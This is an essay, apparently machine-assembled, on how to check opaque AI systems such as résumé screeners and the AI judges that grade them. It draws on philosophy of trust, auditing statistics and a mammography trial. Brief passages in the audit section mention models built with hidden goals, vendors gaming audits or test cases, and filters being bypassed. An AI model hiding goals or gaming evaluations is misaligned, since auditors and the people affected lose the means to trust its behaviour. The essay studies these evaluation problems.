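# Opaque decision systems and the problem of checking the evaluators that check them

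## Why opaque systems need evaluators, and evaluators need checking

An opaque system, or black box, is a decision system whose steps from input to output nobody can follow well enough to verify. Large AI models are the main example today. Organisations use them to screen job applicants, detect fraud and read medical images. Because people cannot check such systems step by step, they rely on evaluators, meaning any person, organisation, test or program that judges whether a system works as it should. Evaluators also make mistakes, and many are now AI models as hard to follow as the systems they grade, so they need checking too.

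Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications for its graduate scheme. A language model (the screener) reads each résumé against the job requirements, shortlists 500 people and rejects 9,500. The employer doesn't have the staff to review every decision, so it uses another model to grade each one right or wrong, and this grading model marks 9,600 of them as right. The head of recruitment has to decide whether to believe this 96% figure, but can't tell from the figure alone whether the screener is good, the grading model is lenient, or both models misread the same résumés. If both misread the same résumés, the grades are least reliable exactly where the screener went wrong.

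The numbers are illustrative, but employers and vendors do work this way. ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Built an AI-Powered Hiring Assistant*, a summary of LinkedIn's own engineering posts, describes an AI agent that reads profiles and recommends candidates, and other models that grade the assistant's output for coherence and factual accuracy. It also describes human-labelled examples that help LinkedIn check whether its quality policies work. The figure of 10,000 is realistic too. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a paper on screening software, reports that recruiters sometimes face tens of thousands of résumés, and *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions firms that screen hundreds of thousands for one posting.

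In this example, the evaluator is the grading model. It is an automated judge, meaning an AI model that grades a system's outputs, an approach known in the field as LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The screener does not count as an evaluator here because it assesses applicants, not a system. The head of recruitment acts as a second-order evaluator, one that evaluates another evaluator, by asking whether the grades are any good. Ground truth would be most useful at that point, meaning the correct answer for each case, known independently of the judge under test.

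How much anyone can find out about a system also depends on their access to it. Outside access, or black-box access, is permission only to send the system inputs and read its outputs. Inside access, or white-box access, is permission to examine its weights, internal activity or code. An employer that rents a screener from a vendor will usually have only outside access.

### Where the opacity comes from

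Inside access would not solve the problem of opacity, as Durán and Jongsma (2021) explain in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, a paper on medical AI. They define a black box as a system that no human "or group of humans" can examine closely enough to determine its inner states, so adding staff does not help. They also adopt the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep an algorithm secret, the people looking at it may lack the technical training to understand it, or the opacity may come from the way machine learning works and the scale at which it has to run.

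Suppose the screener's vendor loses a lawsuit and hands over all its code, weights and training data, so the system is no longer secret. The employer then hires engineers who have built such models, so lack of expertise is no longer an obstacle either. Even with a complete and accurate record of the system, the engineers cannot say why it rejected applicant 4,812.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited four language models as résumé screeners. All four were open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their weights. The researchers could have examined the models' internals, but they learned how the models judged applicants by testing their behavior. They took publicly available job descriptions for 14 roles, built 210 résumés with qualifications deliberately added or removed, and gave each résumé to each model 20 times.

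Burrell's remedies include regulation, audits of the code and the algorithm's behaviour, open-source alternatives, and education. Durán and Jongsma object that surveying the code of an AI system is unworkable, and that explaining it at some higher level only moves the problem. They are surely right about reading code, but their objection does not apply to testing behaviour. They go on to argue that a system's reliability can justify trust in its results even when its workings can't be seen.

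### Written rules and trained networks

An older kind of screening program might contain a rule that shortlists anyone who lists SQL (a database language) and at least three years of backend work. A rejected applicant can learn from that rule exactly why they were rejected, for example because they have two years of backend work instead of three. Since the threshold is explicit, they can also argue that three years is a silly requirement.

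A neural network's behavior comes from training rather than from rules a programmer writes. The developers start with a large set of more or less random numbers, called weights. They feed in an example, compare the output with the one they wanted, and shift every weight very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The resulting weights give good outputs on the examples and may also do so on new cases. A general-purpose language model does most of its training on ordinary text, without being trained specifically for hiring. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many employers use such models for screening without adapting them.

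Each unit in the network does simple arithmetic. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed operation to the total (turning negative totals into zero, for instance) and passes the result to many units in the next layer. If the inputs were years of experience and number of degrees, a weight in the first layer would have a clear meaning, such as how much a year of experience counts. Thirty layers later, a weight of 0.37 multiplies a quantity that mixes many earlier ones and has no name, and the weight matters only in combination with a vast number of others. One of the models that Roy and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120B, has about 120 billion weights, judging by its name. Reading them at one per second, day and night, would take roughly 3,800 years.

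Durán and Jongsma make the same point by imagining that someone halts an algorithm halfway through a run. They argue that people could not reconstruct its earlier states, predict its later ones, or account for its state at the halt. Taken literally, the last claim is too strong, because an engineer can print every value at that moment, but it is hard to know what those values stand for.

Language models can give reasons for their decisions, and the reasons often read well, but they can be wrong. Castleman and colleagues found that some of the justifications models gave for choosing between two equally qualified candidates cited better formatting when the formatting was much the same. Roy and colleagues also found that decisions and stated reasons often diverged. They could check the reasons against the résumé the model was given, but their audit could not establish whether the reasons matched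 the computation that produced the decision.

### What adds layers of checking

Three practical pressures, not opacity alone, produce a stack of evaluators. The first is volume. At three minutes per résumé, a person would need 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks, to review the employer's 10,000 decisions. They could review a random sample of 200 in ten hours and, if they judged those decisions correctly, estimate the screener's error rate to within about three percentage points, which is enough for some purposes. But if the screener got 4% of its decisions wrong, it made 400 mistakes, and the sample will contain about eight of them. An employer that wants to find the other 392 needs something that reads every case.

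In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen attributes the popularity of AI judges to their speed, ease of use and low price, and cites a 2023 industry report in which they already did 58% of the evaluations on one developer platform. Even AI judges can be too expensive at scale. *SAGE* (2026) describes how LinkedIn's search uses a large model trained to grade results as people would, and smaller models trained to imitate the large one at 92 times lower cost. That puts two models between the human judgment and the grade. Meanwhile, people see less of the raw material. LinkedIn claims that its Hiring Assistant cuts the number of profiles recruiters review by 62%, as reported in Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*. Recruiters still make the final call, but they can't choose a good candidate whom the software never showed them.

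Cheap judges also have faults. Huyen notes that the same judge can score the same output differently on different runs, that judges tend to favour text from their own model, and that some prefer long answers to correct ones. She also reports that many models favour whichever answer comes first. Roy and colleagues found the reverse. All four of their screeners picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. The tasks differ, so this may have as much to do with résumés as with newer models. Anyone who adjusted these screeners' results for the bias reported in the older literature would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

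The second pressure is that outputs can be harder to judge than to produce. In Huyen's example, anyone can spot a gibberish book summary, but you may have to read the book to know whether a fluent one is accurate. Far fewer people can mark a doctoral proof than a first-grader's sums. Code is the best-known exception, since a programmer can run it and see whether it passes its tests. For closed questions, such as whether a transaction was fraudulent, experts can label a set of cases in advance and anyone can compare the system's answers with the labels. Open-ended tasks have too many acceptable answers to list in advance.

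A hiring screener has only two options, shortlist or reject, but most of the labels needed to check its decisions are missing. If an employer shortlists 500 of 10,000 applicants and hires 50, it will eventually learn how those 50 turned out, but nothing about the other 9,950, including every good candidate the screener rejected. The obvious substitute is to ask recruiters what they would have done. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) did this and compared an automated judge with the majority vote of human recruiters. Recruiters who agreed with the majority more often also agreed with the judge more often, which the paper treats as strong support for the judge. This is decent evidence that the judge tracks what recruiters agree on, but it doesn't show that recruiters agree on the right people. Castleman and colleagues think human ratings are a poor baseline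 because human screening is so biased and error-prone.

Their alternative is to create pairs of résumés in which the better candidate is already known. They start from a real job description, generate a résumé that meets exactly the required qualifications, and then make a weaker version by removing one, two or three of them, or a stronger version by adding preferred ones. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 chose correctly in 98% to 99% of pairs. When they differed by one, it chose correctly in 83% to 90%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 50% to 59%. Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which do less damage than picking the wrong person. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures may overstate their accuracy, which fell by nine percentage points on average when the test used real résumés.

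The method gives no answer when two applicants have different strengths, which is probably the more common situation. It also needs some checking, because language models write the test résumés. Castleman and colleagues read 80 pairs by hand and threw out four. Roy and colleagues built their own résumés in the same way and showed them to 15 experts in the relevant fields. Average agreement on the suitability of the different versions was 81%, so specialists sometimes dispute even the right answers built into the test.

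The third pressure comes from the people affected by these systems' decisions. A plaintiff in California says that screening software from Workday, a large vendor of personnel systems, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, but the ruling does not establish that the software discriminated (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes another suit, against the vendor Eightfold AI, that tests whether scoring applicants brings duties under the US law on consumer reports. Roy and colleagues point out that European Union law may entitle affected people to an explanation, and New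 York City already requires audits of automated hiring tools.

A score of 96%, averaged over 10,000 people, is no use to someone who wants to know why the screener turned them down. Demands for such explanations push organisations towards explanation tools, which are programs that produce a readable account of what drove an opaque system's output. Durán and Jongsma consider such a tool for a skin-cancer classifier. It might relate the diagnosis to the size, shape and colour of a mole, and present the result as a heatmap or a decision tree. The doctor finds the result persuasive but cannot tell whether the tool ignored variables that mattered or grouped cases in a biased way, because the tool is as opaque as the classifier.

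The employer brought in the automated judge because nobody could follow the screener, but nobody can follow the judge either. Something else needs to check its grades, perhaps a third model, a panel of recruiters or an outside auditor, and that checker can also be wrong. This is the regress of evaluators, in which each evaluator seems to need another before anyone can trust its verdict. In *AI auditing AI*, Shark asks who audits the auditor and replies that humans must remain in the loop at some point, which is hard to reconcile with his starting point that humans can no longer keep up.

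## The regress argument and what can end it

The employer's difficulty is one case of an argument that applies to opaque systems in general. Call anything that someone offers as a reason to trust something else a voucher. It might be an audit, a test score or a colleague's word. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody should trust an opaque thing unless something vouches for it.
2. A voucher counts only if people have grounds to trust it too.
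3. Every voucher is opaque.

The first premise implies that the screener needs something to vouch for it, and the other two imply that the grading model does too. A panel of recruiters could check the model's grades, but nobody can follow a recruiter's thinking closely enough to verify it either, so the panel also needs something to vouch for it. The same reasoning applies to whatever vouches for the panel, and so on without end.

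The argument needs one more assumption to conclude that nobody should trust any opaque system. A chain of evaluators with no last member could go on forever, or it could loop, with the recruiters' judgments used to validate the grading model and the model's grades used to validate the recruiters. The argument has to assume that neither kind of chain gives grounds for trust. This assumption is easy to miss, and one way out of the regress is to deny it.

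The conclusion can't be right in every case. As Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, people took aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked. People had good reason to take it, so at least one of the assumptions sometimes fails, and anyone deciding whether to trust a particular system needs to know which one.

Durán and Jongsma's argument against explanation tools has the same form. Let A be the skin-cancer classifier and P the tool whose heatmap persuades the doctor. Anyone who relies on P to explain A would first have to show that P is transparent, so the question of whether A is transparent becomes the question of whether P is. Durán and Jongsma take only this one step, but a second tool that explained P would raise the same question again.

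Their claim that P is as opaque as A seems too strong for some tools. LIME, for example, fits a small, readable model to the algorithm's behaviour around a single case. It might show that sneezing and headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and that the lack of fatigue counted against it. Readers can't tell from the small model alone whether it matches the algorithm, but they can test this to some extent by running both on new inputs. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) judges such tools by whether doctors make better decisions with them, and doesn't require a close match. That standard makes P's opacity much less important.

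In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) discusses an older version of the regress. His title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put a wife under guard because the guards can't be trusted either. A second guard could watch the first, but then someone has to watch the second, and Hurwicz notes that an infinite number of guards is not usually available.

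In Hurwicz's model, an institution's rules define the legal moves, but people play what he calls the true game, which also includes illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. Suppose a guard can earn $1,000 by looking away, but has a one in twenty chance of being caught by an inspector and losing a job worth $50,000. The expected loss is $2,500, so the guard does better to stay honest. But the chance of being punished depends on the inspector. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. In such an agency the chance of punishment is close to zero, so the guard does better to look away.

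### Knowledge, incentives and capacity

The heatmap may be wrong without the doctor being able to tell, whereas the guard knows what happened and may lie about it to the owner of the treasure. Hurwicz also mentions that there may be too few guards, even if each can watch several people.

There are three regresses. The regress of knowledge is about whether each evaluator gets the answer right, the regress of incentives is about whether it has reason to report what it finds, and the regress of capacity is about whether enough evaluators exist to do the work. Solving one may not solve the others. Higher pay won't help an honest recruiter who misreads résumés, and a skilled auditor is no use if the vendor has bought the auditor's opinion. The regress of incentives also applies to AI because, although automated judges don't take bribes, the companies that sell them have commercial interests.

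Capacity is the easiest of the three to deal with. Reviewing all 10,000 of the employer's decisions takes 500 hours. A second reviewer who rechecks a tenth of that work needs 50 hours, and a third who rechecks a tenth of the second reviewer's work needs 5. The total stays below 556 hours (500 divided by 0.9) however many reviewers the employer adds on this pattern. It would grow without limit if every layer had to redo all the work of the layer below. Sampling won't find every mistake, but it can show how often the layer below makes them.

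### Five places to stop

The most obvious way to end the regress of knowledge is to compare the system's answers with what happened. This denies that every check on the system is itself opaque. For example, a borrower either repays or defaults, and counting defaults doesn't require a judgement so opaque that someone else has to evaluate it.

A track record like this fails when the outcomes are missing, as they are for the 9,950 applicants the employer never hires. It can also mislead when people's decisions have already shaped the outcomes. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The statistics were accurate, but they reflected the care those patients had received. A doctor who took the rating to mean that asthmatics need less care would be seriously mistaken.

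Even a good record covers only past cases. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that measures of accuracy depend on ground truth, which nobody has at the moment of decision. Anyone who had it would not need the system. Relying on a record therefore means assuming that new cases resemble old ones. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer algorithm that learns, correctly, to expect severe disease in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes, and the algorithm then overstates the severity of cancers in that area.

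The regress can also stop at a checker simple enough for people to inspect. Here too, not every voucher is opaque. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the example of a machine-code program that prints "hello world". Someone who knows how the processor's basic circuits work can justify every step, so the program isn't opaque to that person. Proof checkers apply the same idea to mathematics and software. Hurwicz gives an equivalent for incentives, the spikes at a car park exit, which can't be bribed and slash the tyres of anyone leaving the wrong way.

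A simple checker can end the regress only for questions with a simple test. A ten-line program can confirm that everyone on a shortlist listed the required licence, but it can't confirm that they were the best applicants. Simple mechanisms also can't make exceptions, so road spikes would puncture an ambulance's tyres too.

Hurwicz also suggests putting guards in a circle. One protects the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This ends the regress by denying the assumption about loops. Hurwicz says the circle works if watching someone makes them truthful. Guards who distrust one another may well stay honest, but being watched won't deter them if all three agree to split the treasure.

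Having evaluators check one another in a circle is less help in establishing whether their judgments are correct. If three language models grade one another's work and all agree, they may all be right, or they may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing at least some of their grades with evidence from outside the circle.

The fourth ending relies on people who have a stake in the result and the power to dismiss someone. Suppose the guards are corrupt and so are their supervisors, but the supervisors hold elected office. Voters who suffer from the corruption can vote them out, so the supervisors have a reason to keep the guards in line. Hurwicz treats these voters as a third level of guardians. This contradicts the claim that a voucher counts only if people have grounds to trust it, because voters who are looking after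 themselves don't need anyone to certify their honesty. Self-interest can also work without elections. In the agency where bribes travelled upwards, senior judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted the people involved, which helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame. Rules for paying and inspecting auditors are meant to create similar motives.

The weak point here is that stake, power and information often belong to different people. Rejected applicants have a strong interest in whether the screener is accurate, but they can't see its grades or cancel the vendor's contract. The employer can cancel the contract, but it doesn't find out about the good applicants it lost. A lawsuit gives applicants some power, but it is expensive and usually comes years late. Self-interest also won't enforce a rule that too many people would rather break, as in Hurwicz's example of Prohibition.

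Lastly, the regress may end because some evaluators are honest. Hurwicz uses the term "intervenors" for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the standing to restrain others. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard, and Hurwicz takes him to be assuming that all guardians are intervenors. On this view, something opaque does not always need someone to vouch for it, because a judge can be honest without having been checked.

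It is hard to identify such people. Hurwicz says that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them, but a dishonest candidate will try to look the same, so the selection itself needs checking. Similarly, a developer may train an AI model to be honest, but somebody still has to establish that the training worked. Even when it has, honesty ends only the regress of incentives, because an honest evaluator can still make mistakes, such as a radiologist missing a tumour.

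### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma answer that reliability can justify trust in an opaque system. This view is called computational reliabilism, and Durán and Formanek first worked it out for computer simulations.

It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if a bad machine made today's by luck. On Goldman's view, the process has to be reliable, but the person relying on it doesn't have to show that it is, so he rejects the first premise of the regress argument.

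Durán and Formanek think this makes justification too easy, because it can't explain why scientists work so hard to test their simulations, or how to tell a strong test from a weak one. They therefore split the question in two. A researcher may believe a result because a reliable simulation produced it, and needs no further justification at that stage. But the researcher does need reasons to claim that a particular method of establishing reliability is sound.

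They list four sources of such reasons, which Durán and Jongsma call reliability indicators. Take Durán and Jongsma's imaginary dose-AI, which calculates doses of chemotherapy:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares the system's answers with solutions that people already know, and validation compares them with data from experiments or patients.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models that differ in structure and see whether they all give the same result. If they do, it is less likely to be an artefact of one model. Durán and Formanek's example is a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one of which represented individual Italians while the other used populations on a grid.
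- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that work tend to survive and methods that fail tend to disappear. Durán's later example of a failure is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the field judge the system and its results.

Durán and Formanek rank expert knowledge low on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic, and give more weight to verification and validation. Durán and Jongsma give experts a larger role because medicine depends heavily on them, and they add transparency to the list. Véliz and colleagues noticed that this leaves Durán and Jongsma's position rather unclear, since they say in one place that trust doesn't require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

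Other critics accept the general idea and worry about the errors that remain. Lang, in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, imagines software that is 97% accurate. When an ordinary medical procedure goes wrong, a hospital investigates and changes something so that it won't happen again. With an opaque algorithm, Lang says, the hospital may have to accept that an unidentified 3% of patients will continue to be victims. This objection is good but slightly overstated, because a hospital could log the failures and discover that most came from one type of scanner, without understanding the network. But there may be no such pattern, or the hospital may not see one until many more patients have been injured.

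*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies to Paul Humphreys's objection that some errors are so egregious that they should affect our view of a system however rarely they occur. Suppose two dosing systems are each right 99% of the time. When wrong, the first is off by 5%, while the second gives ten times the correct dose. Their success rates are the same, but no oncologist would treat them as equally good. Anyone relying on a track record should therefore ask about the size of the errors as well as their number.

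When a doctor and a system disagree, computational reliabilism seems to imply that the less reliable of the two should defer. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) contains the obvious reply that in many high-stakes settings nobody knows which is more reliable.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answered their critics by stressing that their theory is flexible. They say that indicators can be added, such as measures of a system's uncertainty, and that trust comes in degrees that depend on which indicators are present. They also maintain that their theory avoids the regress that explanation tools face.

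### Whether the indicators bring the regress back

Durán and Formanek had been more cautious on this point, conceding that the processes people use to establish a simulation's reliability may themselves be opaque or unreliable. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. It starts from a random arrangement of households, so if the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the result. They conclude that each source of reliability must itself be reliable, which creates a chain. They say in a footnote that they can't answer where the chain ends, and Durán and Jongsma didn't answer this three years later either.

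Whether and how the regress ends seems to depend on the indicator. Validation stops at outcomes, if there are any, and verification stops at known solutions, if people really do know them. Robustness analysis checks models only against one another, so it is worth little if they share an error. A history of success depends on who kept the records and what they counted as a success. Expert knowledge restarts the regress, because someone has to say which experts are reliable.

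So computational reliabilism is a heading under which the other five ways to end the regress can be combined, rather than a sixth way. A set of indicators deserves confidence only to the extent that some of them rest on outcomes or on something people can check for themselves. A vendor that offers expert endorsements, a list of satisfied clients and the agreement of two similar models has met three of the four indicators, but the employer still knows very little about whether the system is reliable.

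Durán's restatement in *Beyond transparency* puts even less weight on accuracy alone. He now sorts indicators into technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and the social processes by which communities accept or reject a result. His main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, which means that if you draw one photograph at random from each group, the network gives the "criminal" one the higher score about 95% of the time. Durán misreads this as the network being correct about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, it did no better than chance, which they took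 as evidence against a statistical fluke.

Durán thinks the network gives nobody any justification for believing that a person is a criminal. He is surely right, because crime depends on laws, courts and circumstances, which the network had no access to. The test showed at most that it could separate two sets of photographs. A track record is evidence only about what the labels measure. If an employer's labels record which applicants recruiters liked, a network's track record shows only how well it predicts recruiters' tastes.

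Seeing the problem took knowledge of criminology, so Durán has good reason to ask for more than accuracy. But the additional indicators are mostly judgements by experts and communities, who can be wrong too. He accepts this, and says that all such justification is provisional and offers no absolute assurance. That is reasonable in science, where rival groups have the means and motive to attack a result. It is less useful to the head of recruitment, because no community of researchers is scrutinising the version of the screener that the vendor installed last month.

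### When nobody knows the right answer

A track record is only as reliable as people's knowledge of the right answers. In *The Golem* (1993), Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch popularised the experimenter's regress, which arises when that knowledge is missing. Suppose physicists build a detector for a signal too faint for any earlier instrument, and it detects nothing. There may be no signal, or the detector may not work. To check the detector, they need to know what result it should give, but they can learn that only from a detector that works. A second detector of the same design wouldn't settle the matter.

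*Golem.AI*, an essay that applies the idea to AI decision systems, distinguishes two cases. In one, developers train a system on past human decisions and test whether it reproduces them. A hiring model can pass this test by copying recruiters' prejudices. In the other, developers want the system to make better decisions than people do, so they can no longer use human decisions as the standard, and they may have no other standard to use. They could train the system to imitate a recruiter who reads each résumé very carefully, but then they would need evidence that careful recruiters choose better people.

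The essay lists lending, medical treatment, hiring and sentencing among the decisions that have no objective standard. This is too sweeping. Whether a borrower repaid a loan is a matter of fact, even if whether the loan was a good one may be partly a matter of values. Some hiring decisions also have a right answer. If two applicants are identical except that one lacks a required qualification, the right choice is clear, so Castleman and colleagues could build test pairs of that kind and avoid the experimenter's regress for those cases. But if one applicant has more experience and the other writes better code, there may be no right answer.

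According to Collins and Pinch, scientists eventually leave the loop by debating and agreeing on what counts as a valid result. The essay recommends something similar for AI, through public scrutiny and democratic oversight. Agreement can settle what an employer ought to value, such as whether a year of experience matters more than a second degree. But whether the screener follows the employer's policy is a factual question, and a panel can't settle it by agreeing that the screener works.

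### A chain that ends in outcomes

Breast screening shows how a chain of checks can stop without anyone understanding the system. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists read one group's mammograms with AI support, while two radiologists read the other group's without it. The radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

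The researchers could check the AI's readings by waiting, without asking another model or a panel of radiologists to grade them. Many of the cancers that a screening misses cause symptoms before the next appointment, and a doctor then diagnoses them without relying on the AI's reading of the earlier image. Random assignment matters just as much. It makes the two groups alike except for the method of reading and chance, so the researchers could compare the methods without knowing how the AI worked. The check on the AI is a count of diagnoses, which isn't opaque. The employer has no equivalent, because rejected applicants disappear from its records, whereas women with a clear mammogram can still be diagnosed with cancer later.

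The count still needs careful reading. Suppose the groups were the same size and 100 women in the group without AI had cancers that appeared between screenings. If those were the 26.2% of cancers that screening missed, it found about 282. The AI group would have had 88 cancers between screenings, and if those were the 19.5% missed, screening found about 363. Radiologists would therefore have found 81 more cancers with AI, while only 12 fewer would have appeared before the next screening.

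That leaves 69. Some may be cancers that would otherwise have surfaced at the next screening or later, so catching them early would be a benefit. Others may be growths that would never have caused harm, and finding those led to needless treatment. Chance could also explain part of the gap. If all 69 were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's figure from 80.5% to about 77%, and its remaining lead over 73.8% would come entirely from the 12% difference that may be due to chance. This is the extreme case, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because if the AI was finding dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in that group next time.

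Véliz and colleagues argued in 2021 that only randomised trials, not the indicators of computational reliabilism, could reveal overtreatment. They were right that detecting it requires a comparison group, because in a list of correct diagnoses all 81 extra cancers would have counted as successes. But validation can include a randomised trial, so their argument is better read as advice about which kind of validation to demand than as a refutation of computational reliabilism.

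The trial's result also applies only to radiologists working with a particular AI system. No group had its mammograms read by the system alone, so the result can't show how much each contributed. Ferrario and colleagues argue that the combination is the right thing to evaluate anyway. They cite a review of more than 100 studies which found that, on average, people working with AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. A hospital that gives the same software to less experienced radiologists changes part of what the trial tested, as does a vendor that releases an update. Repeating a trial of 106,000 women for each new version would be impractical.

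## What evaluators can learn from outside and from inside the system

Querying a system costs far less than running a trial, so an evaluator with outside access can test every new version. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats this kind of audit as a hypothesis test.

The requirement can be written as a number, g(f), where f is the system and g(f) ≤ 0 means that it complies. For a screener allowed to mishandle at most 1% of applicants, g(f) is its true error rate minus 0.01. The auditor can't see the true rate and has to decide from a limited number of queries whether the screener complies. The auditor can make two mistakes, failing a compliant system or passing a non-compliant one. The usual approach is to set an acceptable risk of the first mistake and then look for the test that makes the second least likely.

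If the screener mishandles 1% of résumés and the auditor picks résumés at random, each query has a 99% chance of missing the fault, and the chance that n queries all miss it is 0.99 to the power n. This falls below 5% once n exceeds ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), which is just over 298, so the auditor needs 299 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The number of queries needed is roughly three divided by the fault rate, so a fault on 1 in 100,000 résumés takes about 300,000 queries to detect with the same probability.

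The queries may cost almost nothing, but someone has to judge the results. At three minutes each, 299 results take a person about 15 hours, and 300,000 take about seven and a half years of full-time work. An auditor looking for rare faults will probably want an automated judge, whose mistakes then become mistakes in the audit.

### What a clean result rules out

If all 299 results are fine, the auditor has good evidence that the fault rate is below 1%, because a screener with a higher rate would produce 299 fine results less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. Even a rate just under 1% would mean that the screener mishandles almost 100 of the employer's 10,000 applicants.

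The bound also holds only for the mix of inputs that the auditor sampled. Suppose the screener rejects everyone who took a career break to care for a relative, and 1 in 1,000 applicants did so. A random sample of 299 has a 74% chance of containing none of them, so the audit would probably find no errors even though the screener was wrong about the whole group. Much of the skill in an outside audit is knowing what to suspect, since an auditor who suspected this problem could write a few résumés with such a break and find it in minutes.

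The auditor also has to recognise a fault when they see one. An auditor who notices only half of the screener's mistakes needs 598 queries instead of 299, and one whose own misconceptions match the screener's errors won't find the fault however many queries they make.

A system with the same clean test results can pass or fail depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor runs 100 queries on a screener and finds no faults. If the auditor presumes that the screener complies, it passes because nothing contradicts that presumption. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, it fails, because a screener with a 1% fault rate would produce 100 clean results 37% of the time. To pass, the vendor would need 299 clean results in a row, or 473 results with at most one fault.

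Cen and Alur point out that this choice changes how vendors behave. A vendor presumed compliant has no reason to hand over more data, since more data can only hurt it, while a vendor presumed noncompliant wants the auditor to have as much as possible. For decisions that can do serious harm, presuming noncompliance seems clearly better, because otherwise vendors can pass most easily by keeping the audit short.

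Testing many requirements at once makes a false alarm more likely. If the tests are independent, an auditor who checks 20 requirements, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, has a 64% chance of failing a fully compliant system on at least one.

### Whether outside access is enough

Cen and Alur think auditors should have at least outside access. The training data, training procedure and network architecture don't determine how the finished model behaves, because the same combination can produce quite different models. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave an emotional reaction five times the weight of a like. An auditor who saw that weighting might well have questioned it, but it took an analysis of actual posts to show that those drawing angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation.

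Cen and Alur add that AI systems suit this kind of audit better than people do. Members of a hiring panel can hide their real preferences when they know an auditor is watching, whereas an auditor can query a model as often as necessary. But Cen and Alur, who leave protection against manipulation to future work, go too far when they say the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A vendor could connect the auditor to a different version, and researchers have deliberately built models with hidden goals.

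*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have much more than outside access. It describes grey-box access, which falls between outside and inside access and might let an auditor see the probabilities a model gave to different outputs but not its weights. It also argues that auditors should see the developer's records, such as training data, documentation and internal test results. It calls this outside-the-box access, which is easy to confuse with outside access even though the two are very different.

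The case for inside access is most convincing for rare faults. An auditor with only outside access often has to guess where a 1-in-100,000 fault might be. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a tiny change to each part of an input would move the output towards a failure, make the most promising change, and repeat. This can produce a failing input far sooner than random queries would. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally display.

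Evaluators with only outside access also can't see which part of a system produces its behavior. If a chatbot never gives dangerous instructions, the model itself may be safe, or a filter may be blocking its dangerous answers. The difference matters if someone gets around the filter. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

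These are good reasons for inside access, but a thorough audit needs random sampling as well as targeted search. An auditor can estimate an upper limit on the fault rate after 299 random queries with no faults, but not after a targeted search that finds none.

In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor of algorithms replies to Casper and colleagues point by point. According to the reply, auditors don't have to rely on invented inputs because they can use all the historical data and see how the system treated real people. An audit is supposed to establish whether something is going wrong. The engineers who will fix the problem should find out where it is, and an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a motive to find problems, or to find only fixable ones. The auditor also need not care about flawed reasoning inside a system that consistently passes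 a good set of tests.

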